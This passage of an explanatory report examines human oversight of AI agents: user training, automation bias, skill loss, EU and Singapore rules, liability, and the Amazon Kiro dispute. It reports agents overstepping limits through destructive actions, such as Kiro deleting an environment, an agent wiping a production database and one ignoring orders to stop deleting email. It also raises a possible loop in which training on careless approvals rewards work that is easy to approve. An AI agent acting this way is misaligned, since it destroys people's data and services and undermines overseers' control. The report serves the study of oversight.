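Long experience in a subject helps users resist an AI's wrong suggestions, but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least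 experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. A course of a few hours is unlikely to protect users better than a career of reading mammograms protected these radiologists.

### Teaching people where a model fails

A course could teach users which kinds of task a particular model gets wrong, so that they know where to look for mistakes. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell them this. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

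The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Teaching also made predictions worse on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy in predicting failures fell from 64 to 12 percent, apparently because people applied a description to questions it did not fit.

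An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people the same descriptions and found that their answers with the model's help did not improve. The two results are compatible, since someone can know that a model is unreliable on a question without knowing the right answer. Knowing this is still useful to an agent's user if they can stop the job and ask a colleague.

Better models have fewer weak topics to teach users about. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. A user who knew about GPT-4o's weak topic would still have been unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors. As agents improve, courses will therefore have to spend less time on lists of known faults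 and more on how to design tests that would expose unfamiliar ones.

Practice of this kind may work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions performed, though repetition alone could explain the improvement. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of AI agents to training and then counted the errors they caught.

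### Making people think before they accept

A deployer can also add *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that make the user think when making a decision. One version hides the AI's recommendation until the user has recorded their own answer. Another shows the recommendation only when the user asks for it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists or "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

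The best-known test of forcing functions is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, forcing functions reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. However, people tended to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

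Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among the people who most need the help, those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the method on work closer to an agent's. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

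The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups in overreliance was too large to attribute to chance, so the study did not show that either kind of question was better than none. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful despite the greater overreliance, which is another reason not to judge such features by how much people like them.

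The questions did not measurably increase participants' reported workload, but participants answered them for only five tasks. At 20 seconds each, questions on 100 actions a day would take more than half an hour, and users would probably start answering them by reflex, as they do with permission prompts. A deployer should save them for a few consequential decisions. When an agent proposes a change to a supplier's bank details, for instance, the tool could ask the manager to type the account number from the original letter before it shows the agent's version. She would then have to look up the number herself, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "I have checked this".

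Requiring effort from users can also reduce safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correction took extra work. If accepting an action takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form, the form will discourage users who have noticed a problem from rejecting it. The tool should make it easy to reject an action and harder to accept one without looking.

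### What phishing training shows

Organisations have far more experience of training staff to spot phishing, fraudulent emails that try to get people to click a link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. About once a month, the employer sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four training pages, depending on their group. Those in the control group saw an ordinary error message instead.

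On average, the groups assigned to training clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered much more, as these four of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
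| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The employees also had to take a separate security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

The effect was small partly because few people did the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Employees who didn't click in a given month received no training that month, yet over half of all employees clicked at least once during the trial.

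Some employees were assigned to interactive training, in which they answered questions about an example email. Those who completed a session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who did not. Employees who completed several sessions of plain text did worse with each one. Neither result proves that the training was responsible, because employees chose whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues argue that if diligence alone explained the interactive result, employees who completed the text version should also have done better, and they did not. They also describe an earlier trial at another organisation in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures, so the reminder may have mattered more than the content of the training.

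There are some reasons to expect more from training people to use agents. Untrained employees clicked on an average of only about 14 percent of the ten phishing emails, which left little room for improvement, whereas the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed 61 percent of silent defects. Criminals also design phishing emails to look genuine, while an agent's ordinary mistakes are accidental. And a deployer can schedule practice as part of the job, instead of showing a training page to someone who has just clicked a link and wants to get back to work.

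Other features of phishing do apply to agents. Employees treat security as secondary to their job, and users of agents may see checking the same way. How hard a particular phishing message or agent error is to spot matters more than training. If a course reduced the odds of missing a silent defect by the 9.5 percent found in the phishing trial, the share missed would fall only from 61 to about 59 percent. A deployer should doubt a vendor's promise of a much larger gain unless the vendor can show a comparison with untrained users.

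### Skills people lose and skills they never learn

Daily work with AI may take away many more hours of practice than the few a course adds. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how this affects people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library. A random half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code that used the library, finding errors in it and explaining the library's main ideas.

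The AI group scored 17 percent lower, or two grade points, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's advantage to running into errors and solving them unaided. This is a concern for oversight, because a person who supervises an agent has to find errors.

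Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. In three of them, participants asked for explanations or concentrated on the concepts, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. Average scores in the other three, which included handing over the whole task, ranged from 24 to 39 percent. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Still, asking an agent to explain its code takes little effort, and the group that averaged 86 percent had let the assistant write the code before working to understand it.

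These programmers failed to gain a skill. The most discussed evidence of people losing one comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nineteen experienced doctors still performed some examinations without the software. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

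The study was observational, so something else may have changed too. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by an amount that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. With only 19 doctors, the researchers could not tell whether everyone had become slightly worse or a few had become much worse.

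Even if the decline was real, it may not have harmed patients overall. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with such software and 36.7 percent without it. The lost skill matters when the software is unavailable or wrong, and an agent user's own skill matters in the same way whenever the agent makes a mistake.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

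*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Nobody can test an agent in advance on everything it might do, so a person has to supervise it as it works. Supervision requires sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and knowledge of the subject. But the agent produces more text than anyone can read, and it does the work that would have maintained the user's knowledge.

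Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could become weaker over time, because developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. If a tired user approves a smooth summary without checking it, training counts the approval as a success, and the next version could produce summaries that are even easier to approve. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

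The experiments support the claims that people stop reading prompts and that AI help can leave them knowing less, but there is little evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting decline in skill. Shen and Tamkin's programmers used a chat assistant for at most 35 minutes. The doctors in Poland used software that highlights possible growths on a screen, not an agent. Yu's study of code reviewers followed people over time but could not rule out that the agents had improved. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to plant the same kinds of error for the same users over many months and compare those users with people who do the work by hand.

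Some evidence also counts against the stronger versions of the claim. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that some ways of using AI preserve learning, and the programmers in Dissanayake's study caught more defects as they went along, though only over a single session with feedback. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan of many steps. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

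The size of the decline matters as well, because a loss of skill doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of a better agent. In the earlier hypothetical, a fourfold improvement in the agent brought no benefit because the user's detection rate fell from 80 to 20 percent. The doctors' rate of finding adenomas fell by about a fifth. If the user's detection rate fell by the same proportion, from 80 to roughly 63 percent, the better agent would still cut the damage by more than half. This is a rough illustration, since the doctors had used the software for just three months and longer use might do more harm.

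Not every lost skill matters. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people worry little about losing speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They are more concerned about language models, which are less reliable and may weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning. An accountant can safely forget how to write a spreadsheet formula if she can still tell when a total is impossible. The deployer should therefore protect the skills that people use to check the agent's work.

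### A training programme a deployer could run

The following programme combines the features with the best evidence and includes a way to find out whether it works, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Organisations may also need a general course to meet the EU duty to support AI literacy, but attending one doesn't show that users catch errors.

The content should come from the deployer's own records of what the agent got wrong. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which failures to teach. *Coverage* is the share of all errors that fit a pattern, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong results that fit it divided by the number of right ones. Suppose an invoice agent made 60 errors last quarter:

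| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice in a foreign currency | 24 | 48 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Invoice longer than one page | 18 | 882 | 30% | 0.02 |

The first pattern is worth teaching because the agent gets one in three foreign invoices wrong. The second accounts for almost as many errors, but a user would have to check 50 long invoices to find one error. However, software can often apply a rule that is simple enough to teach. The deployer could stop the agent from processing foreign invoices and use the training time for errors that no simple rule identifies.

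Users should also learn to check whether a cited source supports an answer, rather than trust the answer because it has a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, doctors who had initially been right resisted 92 percent of the model's wrong answers when no citation seemed to support them, but only 35 percent when one did. An exercise could show users a wrong total beside a genuine invoice and require them to look up the total in the invoice.

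Users should spend most of their training time practicing on copies of real work, some of it correct. For each item, the user writes down a test that would expose a mistake, runs it, decides whether to accept the work and then immediately learns whether they were right. Training should focus most on choosing the test, because the programmers failed most often at that step. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar format for medical students, with a short lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot. Users should also practice stopping the agent, since someone like Yue may know exactly what is going wrong but not which command to send.

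The effects of a single training session don't last. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefits of security training had disappeared after four or five months, and another in which they were gone after one month. A visible failure at work may make people check more carefully for an even shorter time. Short sessions spread over the year are therefore a better use of the same hours than one long annual course.

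| When | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
| Start | Gives everyone a seeded test, then randomly picks half of them to train first |
| Week 1 | Trains the first half for two hours |
| Week 5 | Tests everyone on new errors, then trains the second half |
| Every three months | Runs a 30-minute practice session on recent failures |
| Before every second session | Tests everyone again, before they have refreshed their memory |

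Training half the users first lets the untrained half serve as a comparison group, which most courses lack. Without one, a rise in scores would look like progress even if the errors planted in the second test were just easier to spot. Staff likewise look better trained when a phishing email is less convincing. With 20 people in each half and ten planted errors per person, even a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

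Between sessions, users need to do some of the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with breaks and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. An accounts team might process one in every 20 batches of invoices by hand. This practice takes time from other work, and nobody knows how much is enough, so the deployer should adjust the amount if test results start to fall. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a user who misses a planted error could be given a break or more training, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

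### When to stop relying on training

Before paying for a course, the deployer should work out what share of the agent's errors users would have to catch after training. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a year and gets one in 500 wrong, which makes 20 errors. Users who catch 40 percent of them let 12 through. If training raises their rate to 60 percent, which would be an excellent result, they still let eight through. If the deployer can tolerate only one wrong payment a year, users would have to catch 95 percent. No study of training gives grounds to expect that, so the deployer needs to check payments automatically against the supplier register, whether or not it also trains users.

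If the target is realistic, the deployer should set a deadline for reaching it. If two rounds of practice have not raised the detection rate for a serious kind of error to the target, a third is unlikely to, and the money would be better spent on changing the product or narrowing the agent's access. The same applies if the gain disappears before each retest, or if users pass the announced tests but miss errors planted in their everyday work. Until users reach the target, the agent should keep only the permissions that are safe at the detection rate they have already shown.

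## What laws, guidance and contracts require

In the European Union, even a firm whose agent only sorts invoices has a legal duty to help its staff understand AI. Most other duties depend on what the agent is for, and the strictest do not apply yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU duty on AI literacy, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy in court |
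| 2 August 2026 | EU transparency rules for agents that deal with people or generate content |
| 9 December 2026 | New EU rules on liability for defective products, including software |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots |

### The duty to support AI literacy

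The EU's AI Act places duties on providers (its word for developers) and deployers. VDE, a German technical association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes individuals but leaves out anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who has an agent sort family photos therefore has no deployer's duties. A self-employed bookkeeper who runs an agent for her clients, by contrast, is both user and deployer. An employee normally uses an agent under the employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer.

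Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, however low the system's risk. Its original wording, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that article. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The preamble explains that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

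The change is smaller than it looks, because the old wording also required only best efforts. A firm that does nothing still breaks the law. Firms must also still consider what their people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, so giving programmers and payroll clerks the same course would be hard to defend. But Article 4 sets no test or pass mark, so a firm could comply by running a sensible course even if its users still missed most of an agent's errors afterwards.

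Official guidance on what counts as enough AI literacy is still to come. The European Commission has to publish practical examples, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, has to adopt recommendations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experiences with AI literacy at the board's meeting on 18 November. In the meantime, a deployer can keep a short record of whom it trained, in what, and why it chose that content.

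### Who must oversee a high-risk system

The Act's stricter rules cover *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit.

Article 14 mainly covers how developers build high-risk systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires them to design each system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The developer builds some safeguards into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. These safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

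The left column of the table lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right column lists what each ability might require when the system being overseen is an AI agent.

| Article 14 | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A list of known failures, and a readable record of actions |
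| Stay aware of automation bias | Practice with wrong results as well as a warning |
| Interpret the output correctly | Permission prompts that name the object and the effect |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Backups, and a way to do the job by hand |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A stop control that also ends any running script |

The last row would have helped Summer Yue, whose typed orders to stop did not halt the agent deleting her email.

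The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias. It requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but not to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The article also discusses how hard such an awareness requirement would be to enforce. A developer can point to a warning in the manual, and a regulator would struggle to prove what an overseer was aware of at a given moment.

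Article 26 covers the deployer. As the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Each of these words excludes a common shortcut:

- *Competence* is about what the person can do. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who has the job, whereas a detection rate from a seeded test would show how well they do it. The article does not require such a test.
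- *Authority* means that the overseer can act on a doubt. A recruiter who needs the sales director's consent before she can suspend the agent doesn't have it.
- *Support* has to include time. If she must review 300 rankings in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, without a break.

Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system on workers, employers must tell those workers and their representatives. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the authorities and the developer or distributor. Users therefore need to know whom to tell when they notice such a risk.

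When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

### When these rules start, and which agents they leave out

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). These dates were postponed partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

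The European Union's amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start. The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers replace the models behind their agents several times a year, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new model as a significant change of design.

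Many agents will fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definitions cover agents and that they are not a separate category. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the job it is meant to do, not the damage it could cause. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database would probably not be high-risk, while an agent that can only read CVs and rank the applicants probably would. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary, and Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum has discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice.

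Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent counts as intended for high-risk uses if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft, so having a person approve each result would not change the classification. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

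A deployer can also make an ordinary agent high-risk by giving it a high-risk purpose, and it may then take on the provider's obligations as well as its own. The original developer must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. The Omnibus removes this duty if the developer has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a statement could have to meet the provider's obligations for a product it knows little about.

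### Singapore's advice on what to tell users

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes four dimensions: organisations should limit an agent's powers beforehand, decide when a person must approve its actions, apply technical controls such as testing, and enable "end-user responsibility".

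According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, users should first learn what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Organisations should then consider training employees to work with agents and oversee them effectively.

The framework distinguishes people who interact with an agent from people who use one in their work. A customer who asks a phone company's agent for a cheaper tariff mainly needs to know that the agent can change her contract, that it can see her bills, and how to reach a person. An employee who uses an agent to prepare contracts also needs to learn how to instruct it and how it commonly fails. The framework also warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work.

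Singapore's framework is more specific than Article 4, which doesn't list anything that users must know. But it is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own, although Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, refers to measures that organisations "must implement". The framework applies equally to agents that an organisation builds and agents that it buys. A customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract.

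### Liability when a user is partly at fault

The AI Act sets out duties but does not cover who compensates whom after an accident. In the EU, that will depend partly on the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product. It applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the old rules. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. In some circumstances, such as when the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

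The directive will have limited relevance to most office agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. The loss of family photos while an agent was organising a computer could qualify, but the loss of a professor's lecture notes or a company's booking database could not. The directive's preamble adds that losing data does not automatically cause a financial loss if the owner can restore it free of charge, for instance from a backup.

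Under the directive, a user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. The directive gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. It sets no percentages, so national courts decide the user's share. If a defective agent deletes a family's photos, recovering them costs €800, and a court attributes a quarter of the loss to the father's carelessness, the family would receive €600.

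Courts have not yet decided what counts as fault in supervising an agent. A user who approved a prompt reading "Permanently delete 4,000 photos; no backup exists" would presumably be more likely to be found at fault than one who approved "Run tidy.py". If so, a developer that writes clear approval prompts also strengthens its own legal defence.

Someone else's carelessness does not reduce what the injured person receives. If a repair shop had set up the defective agent badly, the agent's developer would still owe the family the full amount and could then try to recover some of it from the shop. Contract terms that exclude the developer's liability under the directive have no effect against the injured person, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe.

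Firms that lose money because of an agent have to rely on their contracts and on ordinary national law. The same is true in much of the United States. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI, including employers, from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly to blame, so a user's carelessness may reduce what a developer has to pay in California too.

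### What developers' terms place on users

Developers' contracts make users responsible for most of the checking. The table compares two sets of general consumer terms with the licence of an open-source agent.

| Terms | What the user takes on | Most the developer will pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Terms of Use (December 2024) | Evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
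| Anthropic's Consumer Terms (2025) | Confirming the accuracy of outputs and actions independently before relying on them | The past six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenClaw's MIT licence | The whole risk of using the software, which comes "as is" | Nothing |

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in Europe. Business customers usually sign different contracts, which they may be able to negotiate. Developers revise their terms often, so a deployer should read and save the version in force when it signs.

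A duty to check results before relying on them suits a chatbot better than an agent, which can delete a file before the user has anything to check. Safety notices for agent products address this problem more directly. When Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for office files, in January 2026, it warned that Claude could delete files if told to, might misinterpret instructions, and needed very clear guidance about such actions. OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, making it ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases and requiring the user to watch some tasks, such as sending email.

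Anthropic's warning relies on the user to write instructions well, and OpenAI's arrangement relies on the user to answer prompts well and pay attention. Both developers expect skills that they have not tested in the person who accepts the terms. A deployer whose contract requires human review needs someone with the time and knowledge to do it.

### Dividing the duties for one office agent

In this invented example, a Dutch wholesaler with 80 employees buys an agent that prepares supplier payments. The developer markets it only as a finance tool and clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. Three employees use the agent, and one of them releases the payments. Since paying suppliers is not a listed use, the agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

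| | What the law or a contract requires | What the risk calls for in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Support its own staff's AI literacy, meet any transparency rules that apply, and keep the promises in its contract | Ask before irreversible actions, provide a stop control that works, and publish known failures |
| Deployer | Support the AI literacy of the three employees and any temporary staff who use the agent, and follow the developer's terms | Withhold access to suppliers' bank details, compare payments automatically with the register, allow time for checks, and test users with planted errors |
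| Employee | Follow the employer's instructions and the employment contract | State the target and limits of each job, check the payments assigned to her, and stop and report when something looks wrong |

The AI Act gives the three employees no duties of their own as deployers. The law firm Steptoe points out that several overlapping EU laws govern agents, so the wholesaler also has to check its other obligations, such as those on personal data in the invoices.

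Now suppose the agent enters a €4,000 invoice twice and the employee releases both payments. The wholesaler has several possible claims, but any of them would cost more than an automatic search for duplicate invoices would have. It can ask the supplier for the money back. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the wholesaler cannot turn to the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals. A claim against the developer depends on the contract. If the agent costs €50 a month and the contract limits liability to 12 months' fees, the wholesaler can recover at most €600. Any claim against the employee depends on Dutch employment law and her contract.

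The division of obligations changes if a manager tells the same agent to read 90 job applications and pick the best ten. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from 2 December 2027 the wholesaler could have the obligations of both a deployer and a provider. The developer would not have to hand over its documentation, because it had clearly ruled out this use. A manager who has never heard of Article 25 could cause this problem with a single instruction. The wholesaler should therefore tell its staff which uses it prohibits, and deny the agent's account access to the folder that holds job applications.

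## How much responsibility users can fairly carry

A contract can make a user responsible for an agent's mistake even when that is unfair. In February 2026, Amazon publicly blamed a user for an accident involving its own agent, and some of its employees disagreed.

### The Kiro dispute

For 13 hours in mid-December 2025, customers in parts of mainland China could not use a tool that shows what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

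A day after the report appeared, Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same disruption. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | The agent chose to delete the environment | The involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" |
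| Access | Agents had the same permissions as their operators, and nobody required the usual second approval | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Another outage | An earlier one involved a different Amazon AI tool | User error "in both instances", but no second event affected AWS |

The two sides agree that the disruption happened, that Kiro was involved and that the engineer had too much access. Amazon does not deny in its reply that the agent chose the deletion. Its two statements about another outage may also be compatible, because it told the Financial Times that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

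The main disagreement is over what to call the cause. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an agent made this one. The deletion required both access and the agent's decision to use it, so "user error" describes only part of the cause.

It is also unclear which user made the error. Amazon has not disclosed who configured the engineer's access, whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion, or whether someone had turned off its prompts. The engineer is partly at fault if he or she chose the broad access, but if another team assigned it, the error is Amazon's as the deployer. Amazon's remedy included a deployer's safeguard, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

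A similar argument followed in March over outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note whose list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI with safeguards "not yet fully established". Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

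A later Fortune article (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. It also quotes Amazon's explanation that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have", so Amazon attributed part of the damage to its own systems, even if a user made the original mistake.

### The case for holding users responsible

Users know what they want the agent to do, and they often choose what it can reach. They also benefit from using it. If an office saves ten hours a week by leaving an agent unsupervised, it seems unfair for its customers to bear the losses from the resulting mistakes. And if someone else always paid for the damage, users would have less reason to take care, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. A firm that expects full compensation for every deleted file may stop paying for backups.

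*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) is an early proposal for sharing these duties. It divides responsibility among the model developer, the "system deployer" and the user. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, so it may be a software company rather than the office where people use the agent.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The product's maker could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let an unreliable agent spend money, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the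 others.

Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree on basic precautions for each party, so that people can see after an accident who neglected theirs. They also want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated, because otherwise no one has a reason to prevent such harm. They leave the exact division of responsibility open, but suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more of it, while the app's maker may bear more when a consumer uses one at home.

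A penalty improves safety only if the person can act differently, which is the best reply to the incentive argument. Fining the developer who lost 48,000 files would not have taught him how Windows junctions work, and he already had a strong reason to be careful because the files were his. Extra liability for users makes more sense when the loss falls on someone else, such as a client whose records an accountant's agent deletes.

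The argument from benefit also applies to developers, who earn money when people delegate work to their agents. Yet their consumer terms often cap their liability at $100 or a few months' fees. If fear of liability makes people more careful, these caps weaken their incentive to take care, although developers can also lose customers if their reputation suffers.

### The case against

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their press coverage. It compares people who had little control over an automated system, but are blamed when it fails, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An office worker would be in this position if her employer made her approve hundreds of unreadable commands a day and then blamed her for the one that deleted the accounts.

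Elish's concept can be used to excuse too much. The last person involved in an accident sometimes did have control, as when an engineer knowingly gives an agent full access to save five minutes. The concept is a good reason to investigate how much control a person had, but we can't use it to determine the answer in a particular case.

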